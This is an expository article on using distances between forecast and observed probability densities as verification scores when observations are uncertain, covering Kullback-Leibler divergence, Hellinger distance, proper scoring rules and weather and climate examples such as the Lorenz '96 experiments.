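# Distances between forecast and observed probability densities as scores under uncertain observation

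## Forecasts, uncertain observations and scoring rules

A probabilistic forecast of a quantity, such as tomorrow's wind speed, the height of a river or next quarter's inflation, gives a probability for every value the quantity might take. Forecast verification compares the forecast with what happened, usually by using a scoring rule to score the whole forecast distribution against one observed number. Often nobody knows that number exactly, because instruments have errors and many "observations" are estimates that an analyst has pieced together from scattered instruments. Even after the event, people then know the quantity only as a probability distribution, so verification means comparing two distributions. Many statistical distances can do this, and they can rank the same two forecasts differently. Most of the work on the problem comes from weather and climate research.

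On 21 June 2007, a cold front was approaching the Alps from the northwest and setting off convective rain ahead of it. The weather service of Emilia-Romagna, in northern Italy, supplied an ensemble forecast of wind speed, which is a set of model runs with slightly different inputs that forecasters treat as a sample from a distribution. In *Verification in Complex Terrain with Ensemble-Analysis*, Kloiber (2017) compared the forecast for Vienna with two ensembles of analyses rather than a single observed wind. An analysis is an estimate of the weather on a regular grid, calculated from irregularly placed stations. Repeating the calculation with station readings perturbed within their likely errors gives a slightly different wind each time for the same place and hour. The observed wind over Vienna, like the forecast, was therefore represented by a set of values.

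Kloiber found no common method for comparing forecast and observation ensembles and tried six. One summed the squared differences between distribution functions, one was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, one used receiver operating characteristic curves, and three compared histograms bin by bin. The ensembles did not always pass tests for a normal distribution, so Kloiber smoothed them into densities without assuming a shape. Kloiber describes the production of observation ensembles as highly experimental and does not claim that they are correct.

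Evaluators have traditionally ignored uncertainty in the observations because they assumed observation errors were small compared with forecast errors. Kloiber and Dorninger (2018), in *Quantifying observation uncertainty on verification measures*, argue that this assumption needs rechecking because forecasts have improved for decades. Evaluators of seasonal forecasts also often treat reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather, as error-free. Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2023) point to a growing number of studies that find non-negligible uncertainty in reanalyses, especially for variables like rain and wind speed.

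### Truth, reading and observed density

The forecast density f is the probability distribution that the forecaster issues, and its distribution function F(t) gives the probability of a value at or below t. The truth x is the real value of the quantity, which nobody ever observes. The reading y is the value from the instrument or the analysis. In the simplest model in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018), y is x plus independent normal noise with mean zero, and the variance of that noise is the error variance. After the event, evaluators can write what they know of the outcome as an observed density g, with distribution function G.

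People use the words "observed density" for three different objects.

Climate scientists usually take the observed distribution to be that of a *pooled sample of outcomes*. A climate model does not forecast the weather on a particular date, so they collect many readings over years or over a region and take the share of readings at or below each t as G(t). Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, distinguish scoring rules, which apply to individual events, from divergences, which compare the distribution of a series of events with the forecast. Defined this way, g can be wide even if every instrument is perfect, because the outcomes vary.

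The width of an *error density around one reading* comes instead from rounding and measurement error. Pinson and Hagedorn (2011), in *Verification of the ECMWF ensemble forecasts of wind speed against observations*, checked 51-member ensembles from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts against weather stations that report wind in whole metres per second, so a report of 4 m/s covers anything from 3.5 to 4.5. They added a normal measurement error to this uniform spread and cut the result off at zero, since wind speed cannot be negative. The density describes the wind speed at one station at one hour, and it would shrink to a point if the instrument were perfect and its readings were not rounded.

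The *posterior density of the truth* also concerns one station and one hour, but it uses Bayes' rule to combine the reading with prior knowledge of which values are common. Suppose the true wind is normally distributed with mean 8 m/s and variance 4, the error variance is 1, and the reading is 5 m/s. The error density then has mean 5 and variance 1, while the posterior density has mean 5.6 and variance 0.8. The posterior mean is higher than the reading because a reading well below the usual wind is probably due in part to a negative error.

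The Vienna ensembles are hard to classify. Their spread represents station errors, as an error density does, but an analysis also uses neighbouring stations, which brings it closer to a posterior. The classification matters because the same distance can be a sensible score for one kind of density and a misleading one for another.

### Scoring rules and propriety

A scoring rule is a function s(f, y) that gives a penalty to a forecast density f once a value y is known. Evaluators average the penalty over many occasions and prefer the forecaster with the lower average.

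Some penalties reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent, and the penalty is one minus the probability given to whatever happened. Announcing 70 per cent gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Announcing 100 per cent gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so the forecaster does better by claiming false certainty. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the distribution the forecaster believes. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. Economists also use such rules to get people to reveal their beliefs.

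Two strictly proper rules matter most here. The logarithmic score is

s(f, y) = −log f(y),

the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the observed value. Meteorologists also call it the ignorance score. Differences between two forecasts have a direct reading, which *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) spells out: if one forecast scores lower by Δ, it gave the observed value a density e^Δ times as large. A lead of 0.7 means about twice the density. The rule needs a density, and an ensemble is only a list of values, so someone must first convert it, for example by fitting a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and variance. The score then depends partly on that choice.

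The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) works with the distribution function instead:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt.

The term 1{y ≤ t} is a step function of the threshold t, equal to 0 below the observed value y and 1 from y upward. The score is the squared difference between the forecast distribution function and this step, integrated over all thresholds. For example, suppose an ensemble forecasts wind speeds of 5, 7 and 8 m/s and the reading is 6 m/s. Between 5 and 6 the forecast function is 1/3 and the step is 0, which contributes 1/9. Between 6 and 7 the forecast function is still 1/3 but the step is 1, which contributes 4/9. Between 7 and 8 the difference is 1/3 again, which contributes another 1/9. The score is therefore 2/3 m/s, computed without converting the ensemble into a density.

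The two rules treat near misses differently. The logarithmic score is local, meaning that it depends on the forecast only through the density at the value that occurred. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the manual of the forecast evaluation package scoringrules, calls the CRPS distance-sensitive because it penalizes probability placed far from the outcome more than probability placed close to it. Both rules are proper, so propriety does not determine which treatment of near misses is right.

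### Score divergence and entropy

When the observation is a density g, the natural extension is to average the score over g. This average, s(f, g), is the expected score of f when the value is drawn from g. Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, describe it as the limit of repeatedly drawing a value from g, scoring f against it, and averaging the scores. If g is an ensemble, the average is taken over its members.

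Even a perfect match does not bring this number to zero. Drawing values from g and scoring g itself against them gives s(g, g), the entropy of g. A density concentrated around one value has low entropy, a broad one has high entropy, and so entropy measures the uncertainty of g in the units of the chosen score. The score divergence takes this floor away:

d(f, g) = s(f, g) − s(g, g).

If the scoring rule is proper, d(f, g) is never negative, because propriety means that no f has a lower expected score under g than g itself has. It is zero when f equals g, and if the rule is strictly proper, it is zero only then. Although d is called a distance, it need not be symmetric in f and g.

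The CRPS shows the split most plainly. Fix one threshold t. The step 1{y ≤ t} equals 1 with probability G(t), and a line of algebra turns the expected squared gap into

(F(t) − G(t))² + G(t)(1 − G(t)).

Summed over thresholds, the left-hand part is the score divergence, called the integrated quadratic distance. The right-hand part is the entropy, which does not depend on F. A forecaster can therefore lower the total only by bringing F closer to G, which proves that the CRPS is proper. For the logarithmic score, the expected score is the cross-entropy of f under g, −∫ g log f. Its minimum is the Shannon entropy, −∫ g log g, and the difference between the two is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

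Because the entropy contains no forecast, it cannot change a ranking. For two forecasts f₁ and f₂ and the same g,

d(f₁, g) − d(f₂, g) = s(f₁, g) − s(f₂, g),

since the identical term s(g, g) drops out. In the table below, the observed density is normal with mean 6 m/s and standard deviation 1. Forecast A is off-centre by 1 m/s and somewhat too wide, with mean 7 and standard deviation 1.5. Forecast B has the right mean of 6 but is much too wide, with standard deviation 2.5. The calculation ignores the small probability that a normal distribution puts below zero.

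| Forecast | Expected logarithmic score | Divergence from g | Expected CRPS (m/s) | Divergence from g (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g itself | 1.419 | 0 | 0.564 | 0 |
| A: mean 7, s.d. 1.5 | 1.769 | 0.350 | 0.808 | 0.244 |
| B: mean 6, s.d. 2.5 | 1.915 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.174 |

Forecast A beats forecast B by 0.146 under the logarithmic score, but B beats A by 0.070 under the CRPS. Subtracting the entropy changes neither margin. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data, so more observations would not resolve the disagreement.

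The entropy cancels only when forecasts are scored against the same g. If one forecaster works at a site with vague observations and another at a site with sharp ones, their raw expected scores differ partly because the entropies differ. Kloiber's two observation ensembles raise a related difficulty at a single site. A broader ensemble usually has higher entropy, so the same forecast can get a worse expected score against it. The divergence subtracts the entropy but still depends on g, so forecasts can rank differently against two analysis ensembles for the same hour.

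### Which distance, if any

When the observation is a density g, we must decide which distance to use as the score, or whether to use one at all. Every proper scoring rule has an associated divergence, but statisticians also use distances that come from no scoring rule, and these need a separate argument that they reward honest forecasts. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen extend propriety to distances: a distance is k-proper if its expected value, against a sample of k outcomes, is lowest for the distribution that the outcomes came from. A more basic doubt is that an honest forecaster cannot know the reading a day ahead, so a density drawn tightly around it is a strange target for the forecast.

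The literature contains five main ways to score a forecast against an uncertain observation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the information lost when the forecast density replaces the observed one, and extends the logarithmic score. The Hellinger distance measures how far two densities fail to overlap, on a scale with a fixed maximum, though Waghmare and Ziegel point out that it corresponds to no proper scoring rule. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far. The integrated quadratic distance integrates the squared difference between the two distribution functions, and extends the CRPS. Instead of comparing densities, Ferro in 2017, and later Naveau and Bessac, score the forecast against the single observation and correct the score for the known observation error, so that on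 average it equals the score that the unobserved true value would have given.

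## Kullback-Leibler divergence as lost information

Hydrologists at Delft University of Technology have argued in detail for scoring forecasts by information. They treat a forecast as a message to an uncertain user and measure how much uncertainty remains after the user reads it. *Accounting for Observational Uncertainty in Forecast Verification* (Weijs and Van De Giesen, 2011) extends the method to outcomes that are not known exactly. Weijs's doctoral thesis, *Information Theory for Risk-based Water System Operation* (2011), gives the longer argument.

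The basic quantity is surprise, also called the logarithmic score, which is −log p if the forecast gave probability p to what happened. Base-2 logarithms give surprise in bits, so an event with a forecast probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. The wind examples use natural logarithms, which give surprise in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

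Suppose two people are waiting to learn the true value. One has only the forecast density f. The other has the observed density g, and the truth really does behave like a draw from g. On average the first person will be more surprised, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise:

D(g‖f) = ∫ g(x) log [g(x)/f(x)] dx.

At each value x, the logarithm is the surprise under f minus the surprise under g. Averaging this difference over the possible true values, weighted by g(x), gives the information lost by relying on f when g was available.

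For a quantity with a few categories, a sum replaces the integral. Suppose the forecast is a 70 per cent chance of at least 0.3 mm of rain, and the gauge reads 0.4 mm with a normal error of standard deviation 0.1 mm. The probability that the true amount reached the threshold is then about 0.84, and the divergence is

0.84 log₂(0.84/0.70) + 0.16 log₂(0.16/0.30) = 0.076 bits.

When both densities are normal, with means μ_g and μ_f and standard deviations σ_g and σ_f, the integral has a closed form:

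D(g‖f) = log(σ_f/σ_g) + [σ_g² + (μ_g − μ_f)²]/(2σ_f²) − 1/2.

The formula divides the squared error in the mean by the forecast variance, so the same error adds less to the divergence when the forecast spread is wide. The first term increases with that spread. For forecast A in the earlier wind table (mean 7, standard deviation 1.5, against an observed density with mean 6 and standard deviation 1), the three terms are 0.405, 0.444 and −0.5, which add up to the 0.350 in the table.

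### Which density comes first

Swapping f and g usually changes the divergence. Besides forecasts A and B, the table includes a forecast C with the right mean but far too little spread.

| Forecast | Observed density first (nats) | Forecast density first (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A: mean 7, s.d. 1.5 | 0.350 | 0.720 |
| B: mean 6, s.d. 2.5 | 0.496 | 1.709 |
| C: mean 6, s.d. 0.4 | 1.709 | 0.496 |

The overconfident forecast C is by far the worst of the three when the observed density comes first, but the best when the forecast density comes first. The order matters because the first density weights the logarithm. If that is the observed density g, every value the truth might plausibly take counts, including those to which a narrow forecast gave almost no probability. If it is the forecast density f, they get almost no weight because f is so small there.

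The Kullback-Leibler divergence is weighted by the observed density g because the expected logarithmic score is an average over g. Weighting by the forecast instead can also make the divergence infinite when the outcome is certain. If it definitely rained, the observed probabilities are 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, so a 70 per cent forecast of rain adds the term 0.3 log(0.3/0), which is infinite. Any forecast below 100 per cent would get the same infinite penalty.

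Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, recommend the Kullback-Leibler divergence for comparing model output with observations, but their equation 10 prints it the wrong way round, as Σ f_i log(f_i/g_i), with the forecast first. They call this the score divergence of the logarithmic score. Under their own definition of a score divergence, which is the usual expected score minus entropy, the logarithmic score gives Σ g_i log(g_i/f_i). Their formula for normal distributions, which they call the Dawid-Sebastiani divergence, also has the observed distribution first and is exactly twice the formula above. Equation 10 therefore looks like a slip in notation, and their proof that the divergence is k-proper applies to the observed-first form. Computing equation 10 as printed gives an infinite value whenever the model puts probability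 in a category with no observations, which is common in small samples.

### Two scores for an uncertain observation

Weijs and van de Giesen represent an uncertain observation as a probability distribution for the true outcome, given the instrument readings. They define two scores.

The *divergence score* is D(g‖f) averaged over all occasions, and it measures how far the forecasts f are from the uncertain observations g. The *cross-entropy score* is the average of −Σ g_i log f_i, and it estimates how surprised the forecast's user would be to learn the truth. It exceeds the divergence score by the average entropy of the observations, which is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has read the gauge. If the observations are perfect, that entropy is zero and both scores reduce to the ordinary logarithmic score.

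In the rain example, the divergence score is 0.076 bits and the cross-entropy score is 0.710 bits. The difference of 0.634 bits is the entropy of the gauge reading. If the evaluator had treated the reading as certain rain, the score would have been −log₂ 0.7, or 0.515 bits.

Both scores rank forecasts for the same occasions identically, since they differ only by an entropy. The difference matters when comparing two places or judging a forecast in absolute terms. Worse instruments tend to lower the divergence score. In the extreme case, if a gauge is so poor that it leaves the chance of rain at 50 per cent, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets a perfect score. Weijs considers this undesirable when two sites have similar climates but different instruments, and prefers the cross-entropy score there because it measures forecasts against the truth. He also sees an advantage in the divergence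 score, since it can be calculated exactly and does not refer to a truth beyond the observations.

Cross-entropy scores are still not fully comparable between sites, because they include the entropy of the observations, which is higher at the site with the poorer gauge.

### Uncertainty, resolution and reliability

A forecaster cannot tell from a single average score what to improve. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average score into three parts. Weijs and van de Giesen split their information scores in the same way.

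The method groups together all occasions with the same forecast. Let f_k be the forecast in group k, n_k the number of occasions in it, ḡ_k the average observed distribution in the group, and ḡ the average over all N occasions. Then

cross-entropy score = H(ḡ) − (1/N) Σ n_k D(ḡ_k‖ḡ) + (1/N) Σ n_k D(ḡ_k‖f_k),

where H is the entropy. The first term is the *uncertainty* that someone would have if they knew only how often it rains. The second is *resolution*, the information gained by sorting the days into groups that really do differ. The third is *reliability*, the cost of forecast probabilities that do not match the frequencies that followed. A lower value of reliability is better, contrary to the ordinary meaning of the word. Weijs sums up the formula as initial uncertainty, minus correct information, plus wrong information.

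Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on 50 days, of which 35 are wet, and a 20 per cent chance on another 50 days, of which 5 are wet. It rains on 40 per cent of all days, so the uncertainty is 0.971 bits. Resolution is 0.296 bits, because the two groups have very different frequencies of rain (70 and 10 per cent). Reliability is 0.047 bits, because both forecasts were 10 percentage points too high. The total is 0.971 − 0.296 + 0.047 = 0.722 bits. The forecaster could recover the 0.047 bits by saying 70 and 10 per cent instead, but would need better predictors to gain more.

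Suppose the same frequencies came from uncertain observations with an average entropy of 0.1 bits. The cross-entropy score would still be 0.722, since it depends only on the group averages. The divergence score would be 0.622, because its uncertainty term would be 0.1 bits smaller. Resolution and reliability would be the same in both scores.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended this kind of split beyond information scores to strictly proper scores for any finite number of outcomes. In practice, the group averages are hard to estimate. If the forecasts take a hundred different values, many groups contain only a few days, and chance alone makes their frequencies differ from the forecasts. In three years of Dutch rain forecasts, Weijs found that finer probability steps made reliability look worse and resolution look better by the same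 amount, while very coarse steps lost real skill. Steps of 5 per cent avoided both problems. The later CORP decomposition, from *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), also splits the average score exactly into three such parts.

### How observation error changes the measured skill

Ignoring observation error can make a forecast look better or worse than it is. If the evaluator treats the gauge reading of 0.4 mm as certain rain, the 70 per cent forecast scores 0.515 bits. Allowing for the error raises this to 0.710 bits, but lowers the score of a 30 per cent forecast for the same day from 1.737 bits to 1.541. The correction worsens the scores of forecasts that agreed with the reading and improves the scores of those that disagreed, in this case by the same 0.196 bits.

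Weijs and van de Giesen tested this on the Dutch weather service's forecasts for De Bilt from December 2005 to November 2008. The event was at least 0.3 mm of rain in a day, which happened on 46 per cent of days. They modelled the error in each measured amount as normal and increased its standard deviation from 0 to 0.3 mm. As they did so, the divergence score improved steadily, while the cross-entropy score got worse. Ignoring the error would therefore have made the forecasts look better than they were, if the error model was right.

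The result was probably wrong. Most of the deterioration came from days with a reading of 0 mm. With a standard deviation of 0.3 mm, the model gives such a day a 16 per cent chance of having had enough rain to count as wet, though many of these days were cloudless. When Weijs and van de Giesen treated readings of zero as certain, the cross-entropy score hardly changed as the error grew, because losses on some days cancelled gains on others. The result therefore depended more on the shape of the error model than on the size of the error. Weijs and van de Giesen had defined an uncertain observation as the distribution of the true value given the reading, but a normal curve centred on the reading is an error density, not a posterior. A posterior calculated with Bayes' rule would have accounted for how common dry days are.

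### What the divergence punishes

Because the logarithmic score is local, the forecast affects the divergence only through its density where the observed density is above zero. Suppose the observed density lies entirely between 5 and 7 m/s, and two forecasts are identical in that range, each with 80 per cent of its probability there. They get the same score even if one places the remaining 20 per cent between 8 and 9 m/s and the other places it between 30 and 31 m/s.

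Many meteorologists see the lack of credit for near misses as a defect. Weijs replies that a sensible forecaster already gives some probability to the neighbours of the most likely value, so a near miss usually worsens the score only slightly. Any further credit depends on how much a miss of a given size matters to a particular user. Weijs also cites an argument by Benedetti (2010) that two forecasters who gave the same probabilities to everything that happened should not get different scores because of events that never occurred. This argument is persuasive if the aim is to measure what a forecaster knew, but less so for a flood manager, to whom a forecast of 30 m/s and one of 8 m/s are very different mistakes.

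A forecast that gives zero probability to something that can happen receives an infinite penalty, and no number of good forecasts afterwards can bring the average back down. As Weijs recounts, the economist Reinhard Selten took it as an axiom that a score should never be infinite, and used it with other axioms to justify the Brier score. When the forecast event does not occur, the Brier score is 0.96 for a forecast of 98 per cent and 1 for a forecast of 100 per cent, while the logarithmic score is 5.6 bits for the first and infinite for the second. Weijs defends the infinite penalty with the example of a gambler who spreads all their money over the outcomes in proportion to the forecast and reinvests the winnings. The gambler loses everything the first time an outcome with a forecast probability of zero occurs.

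The defence is weaker when the observation is uncertain. Suppose a forecaster says that rain is certain, and it does rain. The gauge reading in the example still leaves a 16 per cent probability of no rain, so both of Weijs and van de Giesen's scores are infinite even though the forecast was correct. The gambler, who is paid according to what really happened, would have lost nothing.

The divergence does not depend on units. Converting wind speed from metres per second to knots divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio is unchanged. A nonlinear conversion, such as cubing wind speed to estimate wind power, also divides both densities by the same factor at each value, so the divergence stays the same, although the ranking under the CRPS can change. The two entropies that make up the divergence do depend on units. A normal error density with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s has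 an entropy of −0.88 nats, but 3.72 nats if speed is measured in centimetres per second. Weijs and van de Giesen worked with categories, where entropy is never negative and can represent the uncertainty left after the observation, but for a continuous quantity only the divergence has a meaningful zero.

### Is it the only candidate?

Some information theorists have tried to show that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the only divergence that meets reasonable requirements. Relabeling the outcomes does not change it, but relabeling does not change the squared distance Σ (f_i − g_i)², the score divergence of the Brier score, either. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is therefore not the only score divergence with this property, although the result is often loosely stated that way.

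Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, prove a theorem about Bregman divergences, which are distances built from convex functions. The theorem has a stronger condition, that the distance must not change under a *sufficient* transformation, which is a recoding of the outcomes that loses nothing useful for telling the two distributions apart. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that score divergences are Bregman divergences when there are finitely many outcomes and the entropy is smooth. Ovcharov (2018), in *Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergence*, treats the two as a single concept.

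Suppose the observed probabilities of dry, light rain and heavy rain are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the forecast probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Light and heavy rain are both twice as likely under the observed distribution as under the forecast, so knowing which of them fell does not help distinguish the two distributions. Merging them into "rain" leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence at 0.192 nats but raises the squared distance from 0.14 to 0.18. Jiao and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is, up to a constant multiple, the only Bregman divergence that never changes when such outcomes are merged.

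The theorem does not hold for two outcomes, where many other divergences also satisfy the condition, including the Brier score's. The Dutch rain forecasts were for a yes-or-no event, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer information scores to the Brier score there. Even with more categories, it gives a reason only to people who accept the condition. Someone who thinks that mistaking a drizzle for a downpour is worse than mistaking it for a dry day wants the score to depend on what the categories mean, which invariance rules out.

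### Ensembles have no density

The most practical objection, which also applies to the logarithmic score, is that an evaluator must first turn an ensemble into a density by sorting its values into bins or smoothing them into a curve. With the divergence, the observations may need converting too. The problem is common, because statisticians' predictive distributions mostly come as simulated samples, as Gneiting and Raftery note. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues remark that climate researchers frequently bin continuous data before analysing them.

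The choice of bins can determine the divergence. Take a forecast ensemble of 5, 7 and 8 m/s and an observation ensemble of 6, 7 and 8 m/s. With bins 1 m/s wide, starting at whole numbers, the divergence is infinite, because the bin from 6 to 7 m/s contains an observation member but no forecast member. With bins from 4 to 6, 6 to 8 and 8 to 10 m/s, it is 0.462 nats. With one bin from 5 to 10 m/s, it is zero. Smoothing avoids the empty bins, but the divergence then depends on the width of the smoothing curve.

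If a forecaster predicts a river flow of 200 m³/s and the flow is 210, nobody considers the forecast worthless, because everyone assumes some unstated margin of error. Weijs argues that the forecaster should state that margin instead of leaving it to the user. By the same reasoning, an ensemble of 51 wind speeds is an unfinished forecast. The method that turns it into a density is part of the forecast, so the score rightly tests the ensemble and the method together.

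He also defines a ranked divergence score, which needs no density. It is the average divergence for the event "the value is at or below t" over a series of thresholds t. For the two ensembles above, with thresholds at 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 m/s, the score is 0.135 nats. Because it gives credit for near misses, it is not local, a property Weijs defends elsewhere. Its value also depends on the choice of thresholds. It can still be infinite, for instance if the lowest analysis value is below a threshold and every forecast member is above it.

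Neither answer covers the observation ensemble. A forecaster can take responsibility for how the forecast is smoothed, but the evaluator smooths the observations, so the forecaster's score may depend on a choice the evaluator makes after the event.

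## Hellinger distance as a bounded measure of overlap

The Hellinger distance between two densities has a maximum value, so even a forecast that gives zero probability to something possible gets a finite penalty. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, trace a similar quantity to Hellinger's 1907 work on operator theory and credit Kakutani with popularizing it in 1948. Much later, climate researchers began using the distance to compare the distributions their models produce with those that occur.

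### Square roots and overlap

The squared distance is half the squared difference between the square roots of the two densities, integrated over all values:

H(f, g)² = ½ ∫ (√f(x) − √g(x))² dx.

Expanding the square gives f + g − 2√(fg). Each density integrates to 1, so the formula simplifies to

H(f, g)² = 1 − ∫ √(f(x) g(x)) dx.

The integral on the right measures overlap. It equals 1 when the densities are identical and 0 when no value has positive density under both. Nishiyama (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance*, calls it the Bhattacharyya coefficient. For categories, a sum replaces the integral. In the earlier rain example, the forecast probability of rain was 0.70 and the observed probability 0.84, so the overlap is √(0.84 × 0.70) + √(0.16 × 0.30) = 0.986, and H is √(1 − 0.986), or about 0.12.

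Taking the square root of a density f turns it into a point on a sphere of radius 1, because f integrates to 1 and √f therefore has length 1 as a vector. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between two such points, and H is the straight-line distance between them divided by √2. Square roots are never negative, so the angle cannot exceed 90 degrees and H cannot exceed 1.

Published Hellinger distances are not always on the same scale. Gibbs and Su omit the factor of one half, which makes the maximum √2, and note that some authors use the name for the square of the distance. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) gives the formula for H but labels it H².

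For two normal densities the formula is

H² = 1 − √(2σ_f σ_g / (σ_f² + σ_g²)) · exp(−(μ_f − μ_g)² / (4(σ_f² + σ_g²))).

The square root falls below 1 when the spreads differ, and the exponential falls below 1 when the means differ. Against the observed wind density with mean 6 m/s and standard deviation 1, forecast A (mean 7, standard deviation 1.5) has a distance of 0.332. Forecasts B and C, which have the right mean but standard deviations of 2.5 and 0.4, both have a distance of 0.412. They tie because B is 2.5 times too wide and C is 2.5 times too narrow, and when the means are equal the distance depends only on the ratio of the larger spread to the smaller.

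### Symmetry, units and the triangle inequality

Exchanging f and g leaves the distance unchanged, so an evaluator need not decide which density comes first. The textbook *Data Assimilation* (2015) adds that the distance satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance between two densities is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Together with symmetry, this makes it a metric in the mathematical sense.

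Because the Hellinger distance satisfies the triangle inequality, uncertainty in the observation can change a forecast's score only by a limited amount. If two analysis ensembles for the same hour give observed densities that are 0.05 apart, the distances of any forecast from the two densities differ by at most 0.05. Two forecasts whose distances from one density differ by more than 0.1 are therefore ranked in the same order against the other. The Kullback-Leibler divergence and H² do not satisfy the triangle inequality, so this guarantee does not apply to them. For forecasts of 100, 50 and 0 per cent for rain, H² is 1 between the two extremes but only 0.29 between each extreme and the middle, and the two smaller values add up to less than 1.

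Like the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the distance does not change with the units, or when wind speed is cubed to estimate power.

In requirements cited by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, Ferson and colleagues, who work on testing engineering models, asked for a distance in physical units, with no upper limit, that reduces to the absolute error when both distributions are single exact values. The Hellinger distance meets none of these requirements. It is 1 between exact values of 6 and 7 m/s, and also 1 between 6 and 60 m/s.

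### The Lorenz '96 experiments

The case for using the distance on climate models comes from two related works by physicists at Oxford. Palmer (2011), in *Towards the Probabilistic Earth-System Simulator*, argued that climate models should include random terms for processes too small for their grids to resolve, such as individual clouds. Palmer illustrated this with a toy atmosphere that Edward Lorenz designed in 1996, measuring the Hellinger distance between its true distribution and simulated ones. Palmer describes the Hellinger distance only as a relative of the more familiar Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two distribution functions, and refers to Arnold's work for details.

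*Stochastic Parametrisations and Model Uncertainty in the Lorenz '96 System* (Arnold, Moroz and Palmer, 2012) compares simplified forecast models with a run of the full Lorenz '96 equations, which served as the truth. The system has eight large, slow variables arranged around a circle of latitude, and each interacts with 32 small, fast ones. The forecast models calculated only the slow variables and replaced the effect of the fast ones with a formula. In the simplest version, the formula was a cubic polynomial fitted to the true run. Other versions added random noise, either independent from one time step to the next or correlated over time, to represent the variation that the cubic missed.

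They ran the experiment with two settings. In one, the fast variables changed about ten times as fast as the slow ones, which makes their effect relatively easy to approximate. In the other, the ratio was four, which makes the effect harder to approximate but is closer to the real atmosphere. One time unit corresponds to about five days of weather, and the "climate" was the distribution of the slow variables over 10,000 time units, or roughly 140 years. The observed density g was therefore a pooled sample of outcomes, and the researchers knew every true value exactly.

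They chose the Hellinger distance for practical reasons. They found it much smoother than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance because it integrates over the whole density instead of depending on one point. The Kullback-Leibler divergence gave very similar results, so they reported only the Hellinger distance.

The Hellinger distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence gave similar results, as expected, because all the distributions were close. When two densities nearly coincide, the divergence is approximately 4H², whichever density comes first. A typical Hellinger distance in the experiment was 0.04, which corresponds to a divergence of about 0.006 nats, and the plotted divergences were of that size. The agreement therefore gives no reason to expect the two measures to rank poor forecasts alike. The closeness of the distributions also explains why Arnold and colleagues could put the forecast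 density first in their Kullback-Leibler formula without distorting their results, although that order favours overconfident forecasts when the densities differ more.

Random noise brought the simulated climate closer to the true one, and noise correlated over time brought it significantly closer than independent noise did. Running 40 versions of the cubic with slightly different coefficients matched the true climate less well than the noise schemes did. In later work on the same system, *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026) found that random terms, especially persistent ones, made the spread of a forecast ensemble grow faster early on and match the forecast error better.

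Arnold and colleagues also tested whether short forecasts reveal which model has the best climate. They made 40-member forecasts from 300 starting points, three "days" ahead, and compared several weather scores with the Hellinger distance. The reliability part of the Brier score tracked it closely. The logarithmic score did not, because it rated models with very strong, persistent noise highly even though their climates were poor, so they judged it unsuitable for predicting climate quality. This conclusion does not depend on the choice of the Hellinger distance, since the Kullback-Leibler divergence gave nearly the same results for the climates.

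Thorarinsdottir and colleagues credit both works with proposing the distance for climate models, but object that it does not always reward an honest forecast.

### What the bound costs

The upper limit of the Hellinger distance matters when forecasts are poor, but the distributions in the Lorenz experiments were too close for it to have any effect. For two normal densities with standard deviation 1 and centres d apart, the formula reduces to H² = 1 − exp(−d²/8). The table compares such forecasts with an observed density centred on 0.

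| Centre of the forecast | Hellinger distance | Kullback-Leibler divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.343 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.627 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.930 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.999998 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 to more than 500 decimal places | 5,000 |

The Hellinger distance gives practically the same score to a forecast that misses by 10 units and one that misses by 100, so a modeller who reduced an error from 100 units to 10 would see almost no improvement. The bound can help when scores are averaged over many days, since one disastrous forecast among a hundred adds at most 0.01 to the mean distance, whereas under the Kullback-Leibler divergence a single miss of 100 units adds 50 nats to the mean.

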